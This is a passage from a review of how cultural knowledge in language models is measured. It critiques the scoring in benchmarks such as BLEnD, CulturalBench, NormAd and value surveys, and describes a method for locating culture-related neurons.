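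The researchers checked their marking by applying three stricter rules to all 48,568 replies, and the ranking of the models barely changed. This doesn't address the objection that some good answers received no points, because a stricter rule can only take points away. Finding those answers would require someone who knows the mythology to read the replies.

The gap between selection and naming is probably real, but the estimate of its size isn't reliable. The marking would have to be wrong on about 110 of the 266 questions to explain the whole gap. That is a lot, although one bad role description can spoil ten questions at once. It is also suspicious that no model named more than 43% of the figures when several could select about 95%.

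BLEnD's scoring has a similar problem. Its program reduces words to their basic forms and marks a reply correct if it contains any of the annotators' answers. This can be generous, because a model that lists six snacks needs only one match. But it can also reject a reasonable answer that the annotators didn't list. This is more likely for Ethiopia, where annotators supplied an average of 2.55 different answers per question, than for the US, where they supplied 4.38. List length can't explain all the differences in scores, since South Korea has only 2.83 answers per question and GPT-4 still scored 70% on it in English.

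Myung and colleagues also had people examine 120 of GPT-4's rejected answers. Partly correct answers and refusals were common for Azerbaijan, North Korea, Northern Nigeria and Ethiopia, which suggests that all-or-nothing marking understates the model's knowledge of those places. Other answers were rightly rejected. For example, when asked for Azerbaijan's most famous basketball player, GPT-4 made one up. A multiple-choice test can't detect this kind of error, because the model picks from given options instead of writing its own answer.

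### One question, four judgements

The Hard version of CulturalBench splits each question into four true-or-false judgements, and the model must get all four right. This avoids the marking problem and still stops the model from comparing options. Each judgement has its own prompt, so a model deciding whether Singaporeans reserve seats with a book doesn't see the option that they use tissues.

Answering "true" or "false" by coin flip gets all four judgements right 1 time in 16, or about 6%. When only one option is correct, a guesser who says "true" a quarter of the time does better, succeeding with probability 1/4 × (3/4)³, or about 10.5%. Always saying "false" gets three of the four judgements right but scores zero, because all four must be right.

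| Model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Accuracy per judgement that would give the Hard score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.6 | 61.4 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.8 | 60.4 | 88.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.2 | 51.9 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.2 | 54.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.1 | 34.5 | 76.6 |
| Aya 8B | 64.8 | 28.7 | 73.2 |

Chiu and colleagues suspect that the gap arises because multiple choice lets models guess the most likely option. But Hard scores would be lower even without guessing, because a model must get all four judgements right. If it judges each statement correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, it scores q⁴. The last column of the table gives the q implied by each Hard score. For o1 it is 88.5%, close to its Easy score. Real errors aren't independent, so this estimate is rough, and a model could get about 75% of the judgements right by always answering "false".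 Even so, o1's drop of 28 points doesn't mean that it guessed 28% of its Easy answers.

Poorly written options are also a bigger problem in the Hard version. One question asks how South Africans like to relax in both summer and winter, and offers going for a braai, hosting a backyard barbecue, heading to a beach bonfire, and camping. In the Easy version, "braai" gives the answer away because it is the only South African word. But a braai is a barbecue, so in the Hard version, where "hosting a backyard barbecue" appears by itself, "true" is a reasonable answer. A model that gives this answer gets the whole question wrong.

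The models averaged 20.9% on questions with several correct answers and 49.6% on questions with one. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models settle too readily on a single answer. But only 142 questions have several correct answers, and without them o1 would still score only about 65%.

Despite these faults, separate judgements are closer to some real uses than multiple choice is. Someone who asks whether ten roses would make a good gift in Russia needs a yes or no about that one option. The answer is no, because an even number of flowers is considered bad luck there, and a model can't work that out just by ranking the roses above a baseball cap.

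### Answering without the question

Chiu and colleagues tested how often the correct option could be picked without using the question. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that related texts get similar lists. For each Easy question, they picked the option most similar to the country's name, as one might connect chopsticks with China. This scored 40.4%, well above the 25% chance rate.

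This finding weakens low scores as evidence of knowledge more than high ones. Suppose a model uses the shortcut whenever it lacks the knowledge to answer, and the shortcut works as well on those questions as on the rest. Replacing 0.25 with 0.404 in the earlier formula then lowers the estimate of o1's knowledge from 86% of the answers to 83%, and Aya 8B's from 53% to 41%. A language model may well use better shortcuts than this one, which would lower the estimates further.

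The test shows that the options leak information, but not that language models use it. To find out, researchers could give a model the options without the question, or remove the mention of the UK from the snack question and see whether the model still picks fruit.

### Turning the question round

The wording of a question can help a model too. *BLEnD-Vis* reverses 313 of BLEnD's questions, including the one about snacks, so that the answer is a region. Mean accuracy across 12 models fell only from 54.0% to 52.0%. Nine models got worse and three improved. GPT-4o dropped from 69.6% to 63.4%, while LLaVA-1.6-13B rose from 44.9% to 50.9%.

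The average stayed stable, but accuracy changed a lot in some regions. Accuracy on the US rose from 64.9% to 77.4%, while accuracy on North Korea fell from 49.5% to 35.5%. The gap between the best and worst regions grew from about 22 points to 42. *BLEnD-Vis* suggests that models default to well-represented regions when uncertain. If so, much of the improvement on the US doesn't reflect knowledge, because a model that picks "US" whenever it is uncertain will get the American questions right.

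The new version changes what the model has to know as well as how the question is phrased, so the overall drop is not clear evidence of brittle knowledge, although the paper presents it that way. Knowing what British preschoolers eat is different from knowing where jelly is a common snack. A fairer test of wording would rephrase the question without reversing it. In the picture version, mean accuracy rose to 69.8% when an image replaced the name of the item, but the researchers had given the image generator the region as well as the answer, so the pictures may contain other clues to the place.

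The choice of wrong options may matter more than the wording. GPT-4 averaged 85.5% across the 16 places on BLEnD's own multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o, a later model, scored 69.6% on the unreversed questions in *BLEnD-Vis*, which come from BLEnD but have new wrong options. The comparison is loose because the models and the selection of questions differ. But BLEnD used GPT-4 to screen out wrong options that meant the same as a local answer, whereas *BLEnD-Vis* relied on a simple check for overlapping text. Some of the "wrong" options in *BLEnD-Vis* may therefore be true of the place.

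## Do tests of norms and values measure what they claim to?

The reference answers in tests of etiquette and values can be doubtful, which is mostly not a problem in quizzes about snacks. In NormAd, the reference answer depends on a rule of etiquette that may not be shown to the model, and value surveys have no answer key.

### Two decisions in one answer

Singh, Pathak and colleagues investigated what NormAd's three-way judgement ("yes", "no" or "neither") measures in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*. They used a corrected release with 2,615 stories. The right answer is "yes" for 943, "no" for 875 and "neither" for 797, which the benchmark labels Neutral.

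The label "Neutral" means that the rule is irrelevant to the story, although it suggests behaviour that is neither polite nor rude. Each Neutral item pairs a story with an unrelated rule from a different group of cultures. In one, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving, while the rule is to dress neatly and avoid old or dirty clothes. "Neither" is correct because the rule has no bearing on what Maria did.

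The model therefore has to decide whether the rule applies to the action (applicability) and, if it does, whether the action follows the rule (conformity). The prompt doesn't explain these two steps, and it offers "Neither" without defining it.

A model might work out that clothes are irrelevant to Maria's visit if the prompt includes the rule, but not if it gives only a country. Maria's prompt names Peru, though the story was written for Austria. Thanking a host is polite in Peru, as it is almost everywhere, so "yes" is a sensible answer, but it is marked wrong.

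Singh and colleagues tested seven models at each of NormAd's three levels of context. Mean accuracy fell from 0.784 when the models were given the rule to 0.546 when they were given only the country. The share of Neutral items they labelled correctly (recall) fell from 0.470 to 0.048.

Neutral items are 30% of the stories but account for about 54% of the fall in accuracy, and this part of the fall mostly reflects missing information. Most of the rest comes from stories where the answer is "no". Recall on these fell from 0.92 to 0.66 because models without the rule accepted behaviour that it forbids, which may well reflect ignorance of local manners.

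The mixture can make a good model look mediocre. Given only the country, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.3%. It got every Neutral item wrong but was right on about 94% of the other 1,818 stories. A model that never answers "neither" can't score above 69.5%, even if it gets every other story right.

### Testing the decisions separately

Singh and colleagues then gave each decision its own question with two possible answers. They scored the results with Youden's J:

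J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For applicability, sensitivity is the share of Neutral items where the model correctly answers that the rule doesn't apply. Specificity is the share of the other items where it correctly answers that the rule does apply. A perfect model gets a J of 1, a guessing model gets 0 on average, and a model that always gives the same answer also gets 0. J is therefore more useful here than accuracy, since always answering "it applies" would be right 69.5% of the time. For conformity, the researchers used only the 1,818 stories to which the rule applies.

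| Mean of seven models | Rule shown | Country and value shown | Country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original question | 0.784 | 0.612 | 0.546 |
| Recall on Neutral items | 0.470 | 0.141 | 0.048 |
| Applicability (J) | 0.629 | 0.237 | 0.045 |
| Conformity (J) | 0.876 | 0.679 | 0.534 |

The applicability score of 0.045 is weak evidence about the models. They were given only a country and had to decide whether "that country's norms" bear on the action. Peru, for example, surely has norms about greeting a host. Answering "they apply" every time is therefore reasonable, but a model that does so gets a J of 0.

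The conformity scores are more informative. When models are told only the country, the scores range from 0.878 for Gemini to 0.098 for Ministral 3B, a small model that rejected 90% of the acceptable behaviour. Some stories clearly require local knowledge. Of the 22 stories in which someone breaks a Latin American rule about gifts, Gemini accepted the behaviour in one and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it in 19.

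Other conformity "errors" are debatable. In one story set in the UK, Alice confirms the time of a visit and arrives ten minutes late. The reference answer is "no", but many British hosts wouldn't mind. Singh and colleagues collected no new human judgements, so we don't know how well local people would do if given only the country's name.

The separate questions also showed a difference between models. A rule applies to a story whether the character follows it or breaks it, so a model should answer "doesn't apply" equally often in both cases. With the rule shown, the two rates differed by no more than one percentage point for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini. Five small open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, answered "doesn't apply" an average of 37.8 percentage points more often when the character had broken the rule. Judging the behaviour to be wrong seems to have affected their answers about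 whether the rule was relevant.

This isn't simply a matter of size. The gap was 55 to 60 points for three of the small models but only 11 and 6 for two Qwen models, one of which has just 4 billion parameters. Singh and colleagues suggest, cautiously, that the small models may not represent the two decisions separately. But when they had one of them, Gemma, write a short rationale before answering, its gap shrank from 56.0 to 15.2 points. The weights were the same, so at least part of the problem probably lies in having to answer at once. (The two runs also used different software, which may have contributed.)

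Ablation requires access to a model's weights, so researchers can do it only on open models, and they often choose small ones. NormAd scores are hardest to interpret for these models.

### Can a better prompt repair the score?

Adding one sentence that defines "neither" raised Neutral recall by 0.333 when the models could see the rule, but by only 0.119 when they saw the country alone. The definition also made the models overuse the option, and their accuracy on the other stories fell by 0.130 with the rule and by 0.061 with the country alone.

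Much of the improvement came from encouraging models to choose "neither" rather than from the definition. Singh and colleagues also tried a vague instruction to choose "neither" if the situation was "neither clearly A nor clearly B". When models could see the rule, this instruction raised recall from 0.47 to 0.66, compared with 0.80 for the real definition. A four-option question that combined relevance and acceptability brought recall to 0.69 when models were given only the country, but they also labelled 59% of the other stories Neutral.

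Singh and colleagues recommend asking each question on its own and reporting both results. This separates the decisions, but it can't supply the missing rule. When a prompt gives only the country, it would be better to drop the Neutral items and report conformity.

This matters for the ablation study by Yamamoto and colleagues, who also gave the model only the country. If switching off neurons makes a model answer "neither" more or less often, its NormAd score can change even though its knowledge of etiquette hasn't.

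### When the wording matters more than the country

Researchers use value surveys in two ways. Some ask a model the questions directly and treat the answers as the model's own values. Others name a country or describe a person and have the model predict the answer, as in WorldValuesBench. Most of the criticism concerns the first use, but some of it also applies to the second.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other leading models of the time 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. They then reversed the order of the options, or had the model reply with an option's text instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114, even though they don't affect what a question means.

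Khan and colleagues' result shows that a survey in a single format isn't a reliable way to tell which country a model resembles. It doesn't show that models are less stable than people, because human respondents are sensitive to the order of options too, and the study didn't measure how much the same changes would shift their answers.

The researchers also instructed the models to answer as people from a particular country would, and compared the results with real answers. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human ones as different countries' answers were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt, built from half of the questions with their human answers, reduced this to 1.94, so people from another country were still a better guide to a nation's opinions than a model imitating that nation.

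Even the choice of answer options can produce a finding. An earlier study forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues reproduced such preferences with a four-point scale without a neutral option. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. This doesn't settle which result is more accurate, since someone who declines to choose may still lean one way when pressed. But a study that reported results from only one format would mislead its readers.

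When they grouped countries using only one or two dimensions of culture, the groups bore little relation to those based on all six. This was true of the human data as well, so the problem isn't specific to language models. They also state that their work doesn't show such evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid".

A later study measured the instability question by question. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map places countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. For each model and question, they computed a noise-to-signal ratio:

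NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The first term is the standard deviation of a model's answers over repeated runs, and the second is the standard deviation over 30 wordings of the instructions. The third is the standard deviation between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 valid cases, so in those cases the noise was larger than the differences the survey was meant to detect. Changing the tone of the instructions, such as from neutral to combative, moved one model by up to 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries.

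"Signal" here means disagreement between models, not countries. If all 12 models held nearly the same values, the ratio would be high even if each model was fairly steady. The ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map all landed on its self-expression side. The survey could support that general finding, but not a claim that a particular model is closer to Sweden than to Canada.

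### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Unstable answers are easy to detect by repeating the survey. A steady habit of agreeing, or of picking high numbers, is harder to detect because it looks like a consistent opinion. Psychologists check for it by including statements with opposite meanings. For example, a worrier should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool".

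Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this check to 56 models, using a personality questionnaire with 300 items. They describe each answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the trait, such as a tendency to worry. The value of k is +1 for ordinary statements and −1 for reversed ones. The bias, b, pushes all answers in the same direction regardless of content. On a five-point scale, a worrier might answer 4 to the first statement and 2 to the second, which gives θ = 4 and b = 0. A respondent who answers 4 to both has θ = 3, the midpoint, and b = 1. The second respondent has shown a habit of agreeing and no tendency to worry.

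Among 20,993 people, average answers to ordinary and reversed statements were negatively correlated for each of five personality traits (−0.69 to −0.82). Among the models, they were positively correlated (+0.61 to +0.81), so models that agreed more with the statements also tended to agree more with their opposites. Meyer and colleagues calculated from these figures that bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of those between people.

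Some models are biased toward agreeing with everything and others toward disagreeing. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a similar split on yes-or-no questions. The bias was smaller in proprietary models than in open ones, but it didn't disappear.

The percentages describe differences between models, not how any one model arrives at an answer. If developers had trained all 56 models to have similar personalities, even a mild bias would account for most of the remaining variation. Meyer and colleagues also tested only personality and attitudes to risk, so the figures may not hold for cultural values. But the method would be easy to apply to any survey in which some statements express a value and others express its opposite.

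### What averaging can fix

Defenders of surveys can reply that no one should rely on a single question, because errors tend to cancel out over many. This is true of random noise but not necessarily of bias. In the model used by Meyer and colleagues, if a share p of the statements is reversed, the average score after correcting for direction is

average = θ + (1 − 2p)b

plus noise that shrinks as the survey gets longer. If half the statements are reversed, the bias cancels. If none are, it remains in full, however many questions there are.

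Such a survey will also look reliable. Researchers often judge a questionnaire by whether the answers to its items agree with one another, and a model that says yes to everything passes that test easily. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, the models' answers agreed less as the share of reversed items rose (a correlation of −0.95), and with balanced items the agreement fell to about zero.

Another reply is that rankings may be trustworthy even when scores are not. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices, such as one favouring obedience and one favouring autonomy. The models chose the autonomous or secular option 79.7% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but only 57.3% when acting on a user's behalf. The ranking of the models changed less. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the rankings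 across the four roles the models were given was 0.740 for obedience against autonomy and 0.510 for religious against secular values. Random rankings would average 0.25. Models at the top and bottom mostly stayed there, while some in the middle moved by as many as 14 places.

This is good evidence that something about the models is stable, but it could be a habit of choosing the second option. The autonomous or secular choice came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify it automatically, and they never swapped the options in the main experiment. A model that favours second options would therefore rank high in every role. A pilot had found no substantial effect of order, but Didenko and colleagues acknowledge that its surviving records don't give its size.

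The people who build value surveys defend national averages on different grounds. Their critics argue that if answers correlate differently in different countries, people must understand the questions differently, so the averages aren't comparable. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) answer that much of this difference is a mathematical effect. Where almost everyone gives God the maximum importance, for example, the answers vary too little to correlate much with others. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel argues that a score's "external linkages" matter more than its internal coherence, so a score is worth keeping if it relates to other things in the expected way.

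Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reject several of these arguments as conceptually and statistically incorrect, and the dispute isn't settled. But even if Welzel is right about people, his defence doesn't yet help with models. His criterion is close to Cronbach and Meehl's network of expected relations, and the known relations for models are weak. Didenko and colleagues cite one study in which models' stated values had correlations below 0.3 with their choices in a donation task. In another, the median correlation between questionnaire answers and free-text responses to situations was 0.04.

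The defence works better for predictions about countries, because researchers can compare them with real survey results. But a model may score well without distinguishing between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models placed all countries close together, near the middle of almost every scale, while the human results looked markedly different.

The scoring rule that Yamamoto and colleagues use for WorldValuesBench rewards this kind of caution. Suppose a model ignores both the question and the country and always answers 2 on a four-point scale. It scores 67, 100, 50 or 33, depending on whether the country's most common answer is 1, 2, 3 or 4. If those answers are equally frequent, it averages 62.5, well above the 50 expected from guessing.

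Close averages can also hide odd combinations of opinions. For example, people who want a larger role for religion are more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, checked whether models reproduce such links, treating each conversation with a model as one respondent. In its best set-up, a small Mistral model came about as close to American averages as Western countries are to one another. But the links between its answers differed from the American ones by 1.62 on his measure, while the human populations he compared differed from one another by 0.64 to 0.95. This gap matters a lot when a model is used in place of survey respondents, though it matters little for predicting a national average.

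Some of these faults have simple remedies. Researchers can repeat each question in several wordings and reverse the scale on half of the items, although Meyer and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether reversing the scale removes the bias. They can also have models state a probability for every option, as *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) does, so that a divided country isn't reduced to one answer. For country predictions, it would help to report the score a model would get by giving every country the world's most common answer, because only the margin above that score is evidence that the model knows how countries' values differ.

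## Do models apply cultural knowledge when a situation calls for it?

Suppose a festival wants a speaker on Feng Shui and is choosing between two equally experienced presenters, a Chinese person and a Caucasian American. Language models asked which one the festival should choose often answer that either would do, but the same models usually pick the Chinese person when asked only which of the two identities is more associated with Feng Shui.

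*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) treats this as a gap between what models know and what they act on. Its questions come from *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025), which set out to test whether models treat groups differently when the context warrants it.

For 66 cultural items, such as Feng Shui and the Holi festival, Floro and Benedetto wrote 847 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair offers a person whose identity is linked to the item and a person whose identity isn't. The other prompt replaces the linked identity with an unrelated one and changes nothing else. For each prompt they computed

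S = log [ P(either) / (P(first person) + P(second person)) ]

and took the average difference in S between the two prompts as the strength of the tie between item and identity. A fixed preference for answering "either" cancels out. They then removed the scenario, asked directly about the association, and repeated the calculation. In eight models, the shift was 3.3 to 6 times as large for the direct question as for the decision. From this they conclude that models know three to six times more than they act on.

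That wording is misleading, because the figure is a ratio of shifts on a logarithmic scale and not a count of facts. The results for the four models with instruction training show the difference:

| Model | Shift, direct question | Shift, decision | Ratio | Picks linked person, direct question | Picks linked person, decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12.31 | 3.45 | 3.6 | 85% | 27% |
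| Gemma-2-9B | 8.69 | 1.95 | 4.5 | 89% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.90 | 0.98 | 5.0 | 84% | 61% |
| Nemo-12B | 4.57 | 0.91 | 5.0 | 93% | 71% |

Mistral has the lowest ratio but one of the widest gaps in behaviour, and Nemo has the narrowest gap despite a ratio of 5. Mistral favours "either" so strongly that even a large shift seldom changes its answer, while Nemo tends to pick one person even when neither has a link to the item. The percentages are better evidence than the ratios, and they show a gap in every model.

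### Blocking the link

An attention module has several heads, each with its own pattern of links between words. The prompt mentions Feng Shui before it lists the presenters, so a head can draw on the earlier words when the model processes "Chinese person". Floro and Benedetto looked for heads whose attention between identity and item distinguished the two kinds of prompt. They found two or three such heads in each model, all in layers 7 to 16.

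Within those heads, the researchers then blocked only the connections from the linked identity to the item. This weakened the tie by 9 to 23%, depending on the model. Blocking the connections from the other person to the item didn't weaken it. They also drew random heads from the same layers, 100 times for each of the four models in the table. The average change was at most 0.2%, and none of the 400 draws had as large an effect as the chosen heads.

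These heads contribute to the tie, but more than three quarters of it remains without them. Their contribution may be larger than this suggests, since later layers can compensate for a blocked link. The randomly drawn heads are also a fairly easy comparison, because many of them probably pass little information between those particular words, so blocking them removes almost nothing. A stricter control would use other heads that connect the words strongly.

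Floro and Benedetto argue that the bottleneck is routing knowledge to the decision. Their results from blocking the heads support this only weakly, because blocking also reduced the shift on the direct question, by 31% in Llama, 27% in Mistral and 12% in Nemo. Gemma was the only model in which blocking reduced the shift more on the decision than on the direct question (13% against 5%). So in most of the models, the heads seem to carry the association itself and not just control its use. Amplifying the links two- or threefold raised the share of answers naming the linked person by only 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

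### Should the festival choose by ethnicity?

A model that answers "either" may still know where Feng Shui comes from. The presenters are equally experienced, and US federal law generally forbids discrimination by ethnicity, although Wang and colleagues note that it has many exceptions. Other items in their set are easier to defend, such as one asking whether a Lakota tribal member or a Caucasian American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. Floro and Benedetto leave open the moral question of whether a model should differentiate in such cases. They use the benchmark's labels for "correct" answers without endorsing them.

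When Wang and colleagues added instructions to be unbiased, three large models differentiated less in nearly every test, especially on questions about values. But training models to be even-handed can't explain the whole gap, because the gap also appears in versions without instruction training. Instruction training also had opposite effects on two models, cutting the share of decisions in which Gemma picked the linked person from 59% to 26% but raising Nemo's from 48% to 71%.

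Units of measurement avoid the moral problem, since nobody would call it discrimination to give a French user a temperature in Celsius. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) uses conversations in which the user drops hints, such as buying a thermometer at Fnac.com, and then asks about a picture. After one hint, the best model in each family named the user's country about 80% of the time, and after two hints it was almost always right. The models' choice of units improved much more slowly with more hints. When the prompt told them to work out the user's background first, the larger models nearly closed the gap.

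This is the clearest case of unused knowledge, because the models can identify the country and changing their instructions largely fixes the problem. It is also a narrow case because, unlike most etiquette, units are fixed conventions. People make mistakes too. Annotators playing the chatbot chose the expected unit a little over 85% of the time, and somewhat less often in control conversations with American users.

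### Questions that leave the culture unnamed

People rarely begin a question with "in Portugal", so for *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) collected 327 questions in European Portuguese that don't name the country, such as one asking in what year the republican revolution took place. They gave each model the questions alone and again with an instruction to assume Portuguese culture. For comparison, they adapted 232 questions from BLEnD, most of which name the country. Both sets require written answers.

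| Accuracy (%) | Unnamed culture, question alone | Unnamed culture, with instruction | BLEnD-style, question alone | BLEnD-style, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |

Gemini evidently had many of the facts but didn't answer as if the question were about Portugal. Gervásio, a version of Llama with further training on Portuguese, beats Llama by 14 points on the questions without the instruction but falls slightly behind when both models have it. The extra training seems to have taught Gervásio to answer for Portugal by default more than it added new facts about the country.

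The best model also changes between the two sets, but Gemini leads by only 8 questions on the BLEnD-style set and Gervásio by 13 on the new one, so the change could easily be chance. Scores are low partly because the guidelines asked the question writers, nine students aged 19 to 25, to prefer questions that ChatGPT and similar systems get wrong. A model could also reasonably ask which country the user means, but Branco and colleagues would count that as wrong because their program checks only for the expected words.

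### When the scene hides the concept

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?*, also withhold a cue, the cultural concept on which the answer depends. Their 4,530 items in Chinese and Spanish place 210 concepts in scenes such as weddings, film discussions and mourning rituals. One concept is the Chinese idea of *yuan*, which the Spanish word for destiny captures poorly. About 62% of the items are multiple choice, 20% are true or false and 17% need a short answer.

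GPT-4o scored 0.41 in Chinese without help, 0.85 with a one-sentence definition of the concept and 0.91 with a detailed explanation. Guo and colleagues infer that models often have the knowledge but fail to retrieve it. The results don't establish this, because a definition can also supply knowledge the model lacks. The detailed explanation may nearly state the answer.

The study has no matched set of ordinary multiple-choice questions, so it can't show how much the scenes lower the scores. CulturalBench offers a rough comparison. GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by 19 points on its four-option questions, but in this study led by only three points in Chinese and one in Spanish. The two models may be about equally weak at what the new items test, or the items may be worse at distinguishing between models.

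Some of the lowest scores also reflect the marking, because Guo and colleagues count missing answers as wrong. One small Llama model scored 0.04 in Chinese, although guessing at random on the true-or-false items and getting everything else wrong would earn about 0.10. A score this low probably has more to do with failing to follow the answer format than with lacking cultural knowledge.

### Asking for the reason

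Another approach is to have the model explain its judgement. Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, tested ten models on four sets of situations, including NormAd's stories about manners. They drew 1,000 items from each set and ran every item twice, once for a bare verdict and once for a fuller answer. GPT-5 then marked the fuller answers on a different quality for each set:

- **Coverage** of the relevant norm, on NormAd: 0.40–0.55 across the ten models.
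- **Specificity** to the subgroup in question, such as an ethnic or religious minority: 0.39–0.58.
- **Connotation**, meaning a correct reading of a cultural symbol: 0.54–0.79.
- **Coherence** in linking the person, the situation and the norm: 0.30–0.81.

Vo and Koyejo conclude that verdicts without explanations systematically overestimate cultural competence, but their accuracy figures are mixed. Models mostly scored higher without explanations when every item counted equally, except on NormAd, though the average was higher with explanations (0.74 against 0.67) when each type of answer counted equally. The scores for the explanations are better evidence for their claim, since a model can give the right verdict for a poor reason.

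Even those scores need careful interpretation, because a sensible explanation of one of NormAd's neutral stories, where the rule is unrelated, would probably get no credit for coverage. The study doesn't compare how the models rank under the two formats, but no model led on every quality, with Qwen3-235B highest on coherence and Claude Sonnet 4 highest on coverage.

Three people checked GPT-5's marking on 400 answers. Agreement among them ranged from 0.65 for specificity to 0.79 for connotation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-5's marks correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81. There was serious disagreement in 78 cases, most often over distinctions between subgroups. The marking is therefore least reliable on variation within countries, which most benchmarks ignore. Three annotators can't have first-hand knowledge of the minorities in 145 countries, so they could agree and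 still be wrong.

### The same scenes with and without options

When benchmarks use different questions, it is hard to tell whether asking for advice changes how models rank. *CultureForest* (2026) avoids this problem by using the same 5,378 scenarios in several formats. Llama-3.3-70B scored 96.0% on multiple choice, second among the 14 large models, but came second to last when it had to write its own response. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest multiple-choice score, 91.5%, but ranked first on written responses. Across the 14 models, the rank correlation between the two formats is about −0.1.

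So multiple-choice scores barely help identify which large model writes the best responses, partly because all 14 large models scored between 91% and 97%. The scores do separate the large models from the five small ones in the study, which scored 59–86%.

The written scores also have problems. A small trained model checks each response against three norms, and a response loses points for leaving one out. Responses rarely violate a norm outright (1.5% or less in the models with a published breakdown), so a low score mostly means that the response didn't address a norm. Mistral-7B trails Llama-3.3-70B by 14 points on multiple choice but narrowly beats it on written responses. Some of the changes in ranking between the two formats may reflect style, because longer responses have more chances to mention all three norms.

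Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, make a similar comparison with 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. One asks what an Indonesian host should do with a wrapped birthday present, where the expected answer is to put it aside and open it later. With the country named, all three models did better when choosing between two options than when giving free advice. Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores overstate how models behave in open-ended use. But most of the difference disappears after correcting for blind guesses, which succeed half the time here:

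| Model | Two options (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) | Free advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.6 | 51 | 58.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7 | 67 | 63.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 87.3 | 75 | 74.5 |

The correction is only approximate. The two AI judges seem to have marked the advice reasonably well, since their labels matched human labels about 86% of the time, though this comparison used only 105 labels.

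Stronger evidence of unused knowledge comes from prompts that name the country but state a false norm, for example that Indonesians open presents immediately. The share of good advice fell to about 17% for Llama and Gemma and 43% for Qwen. When the researchers blocked Llama's attention to the false statement, its share rose from 18% to 58%, almost the same as without the statement. The model still had the knowledge but followed the prompt. That isn't always a fault, because a user may know a particular family's habits, which are a better guide than any general rule.

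Models sometimes fail to use the cultural knowledge they have, but that knowledge can also be thin. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' estimates with people's ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. On average, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They also often misjudged which societies were more accepting of a behaviour. The prompts asked for these ratings directly, so failing to notice that culture mattered can't explain the errors.

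## How are the neurons behind cultural answers found?

Most of the evidence so far comes from models' answers. To find which neurons help produce those answers, Yamamoto and colleagues developed CULNIG (Culture Neuron Identification Pipeline with Gradient-based Scoring). They presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They score every neuron on cultural questions, discard the neurons that seem to help for other reasons, and switch off the rest.

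Researchers look for culture-general neurons, which raise the probability of correct cultural answers across many countries, and culture-specific neurons, which contribute mainly to answers about one country.

The researchers applied the method to six open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters and ran most of their checks on Gemma-3-12B. This model has about 1.13 million candidate neurons, of which about 737,000 are gates in the MLP modules. The rest are in the attention modules, which compute a query, a key and a value for each token. Each of these is a list of numbers, and each number counts as a neuron. Comparing one token's query with other tokens' keys determines how much of each value is passed on.

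### Scoring a neuron

Yamamoto and colleagues used 12,701 questions for the search, so switching off Gemma's neurons one at a time would take more than 14 billion runs. They use an attribution score instead:

s = n × ∂P/∂n

Here n is the neuron's value and P is the probability of the correct answer. The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which P changes when n changes slightly. A single backward calculation through the model gives every neuron's gradient, so computing all the scores took at most four hours per model.

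The formula comes from treating P as a curve that depends on n and replacing the curve with a straight line. If the neuron's actual value is a, then for any other value u,

P(u) ≈ P(a) + P′(a) × (u − a)

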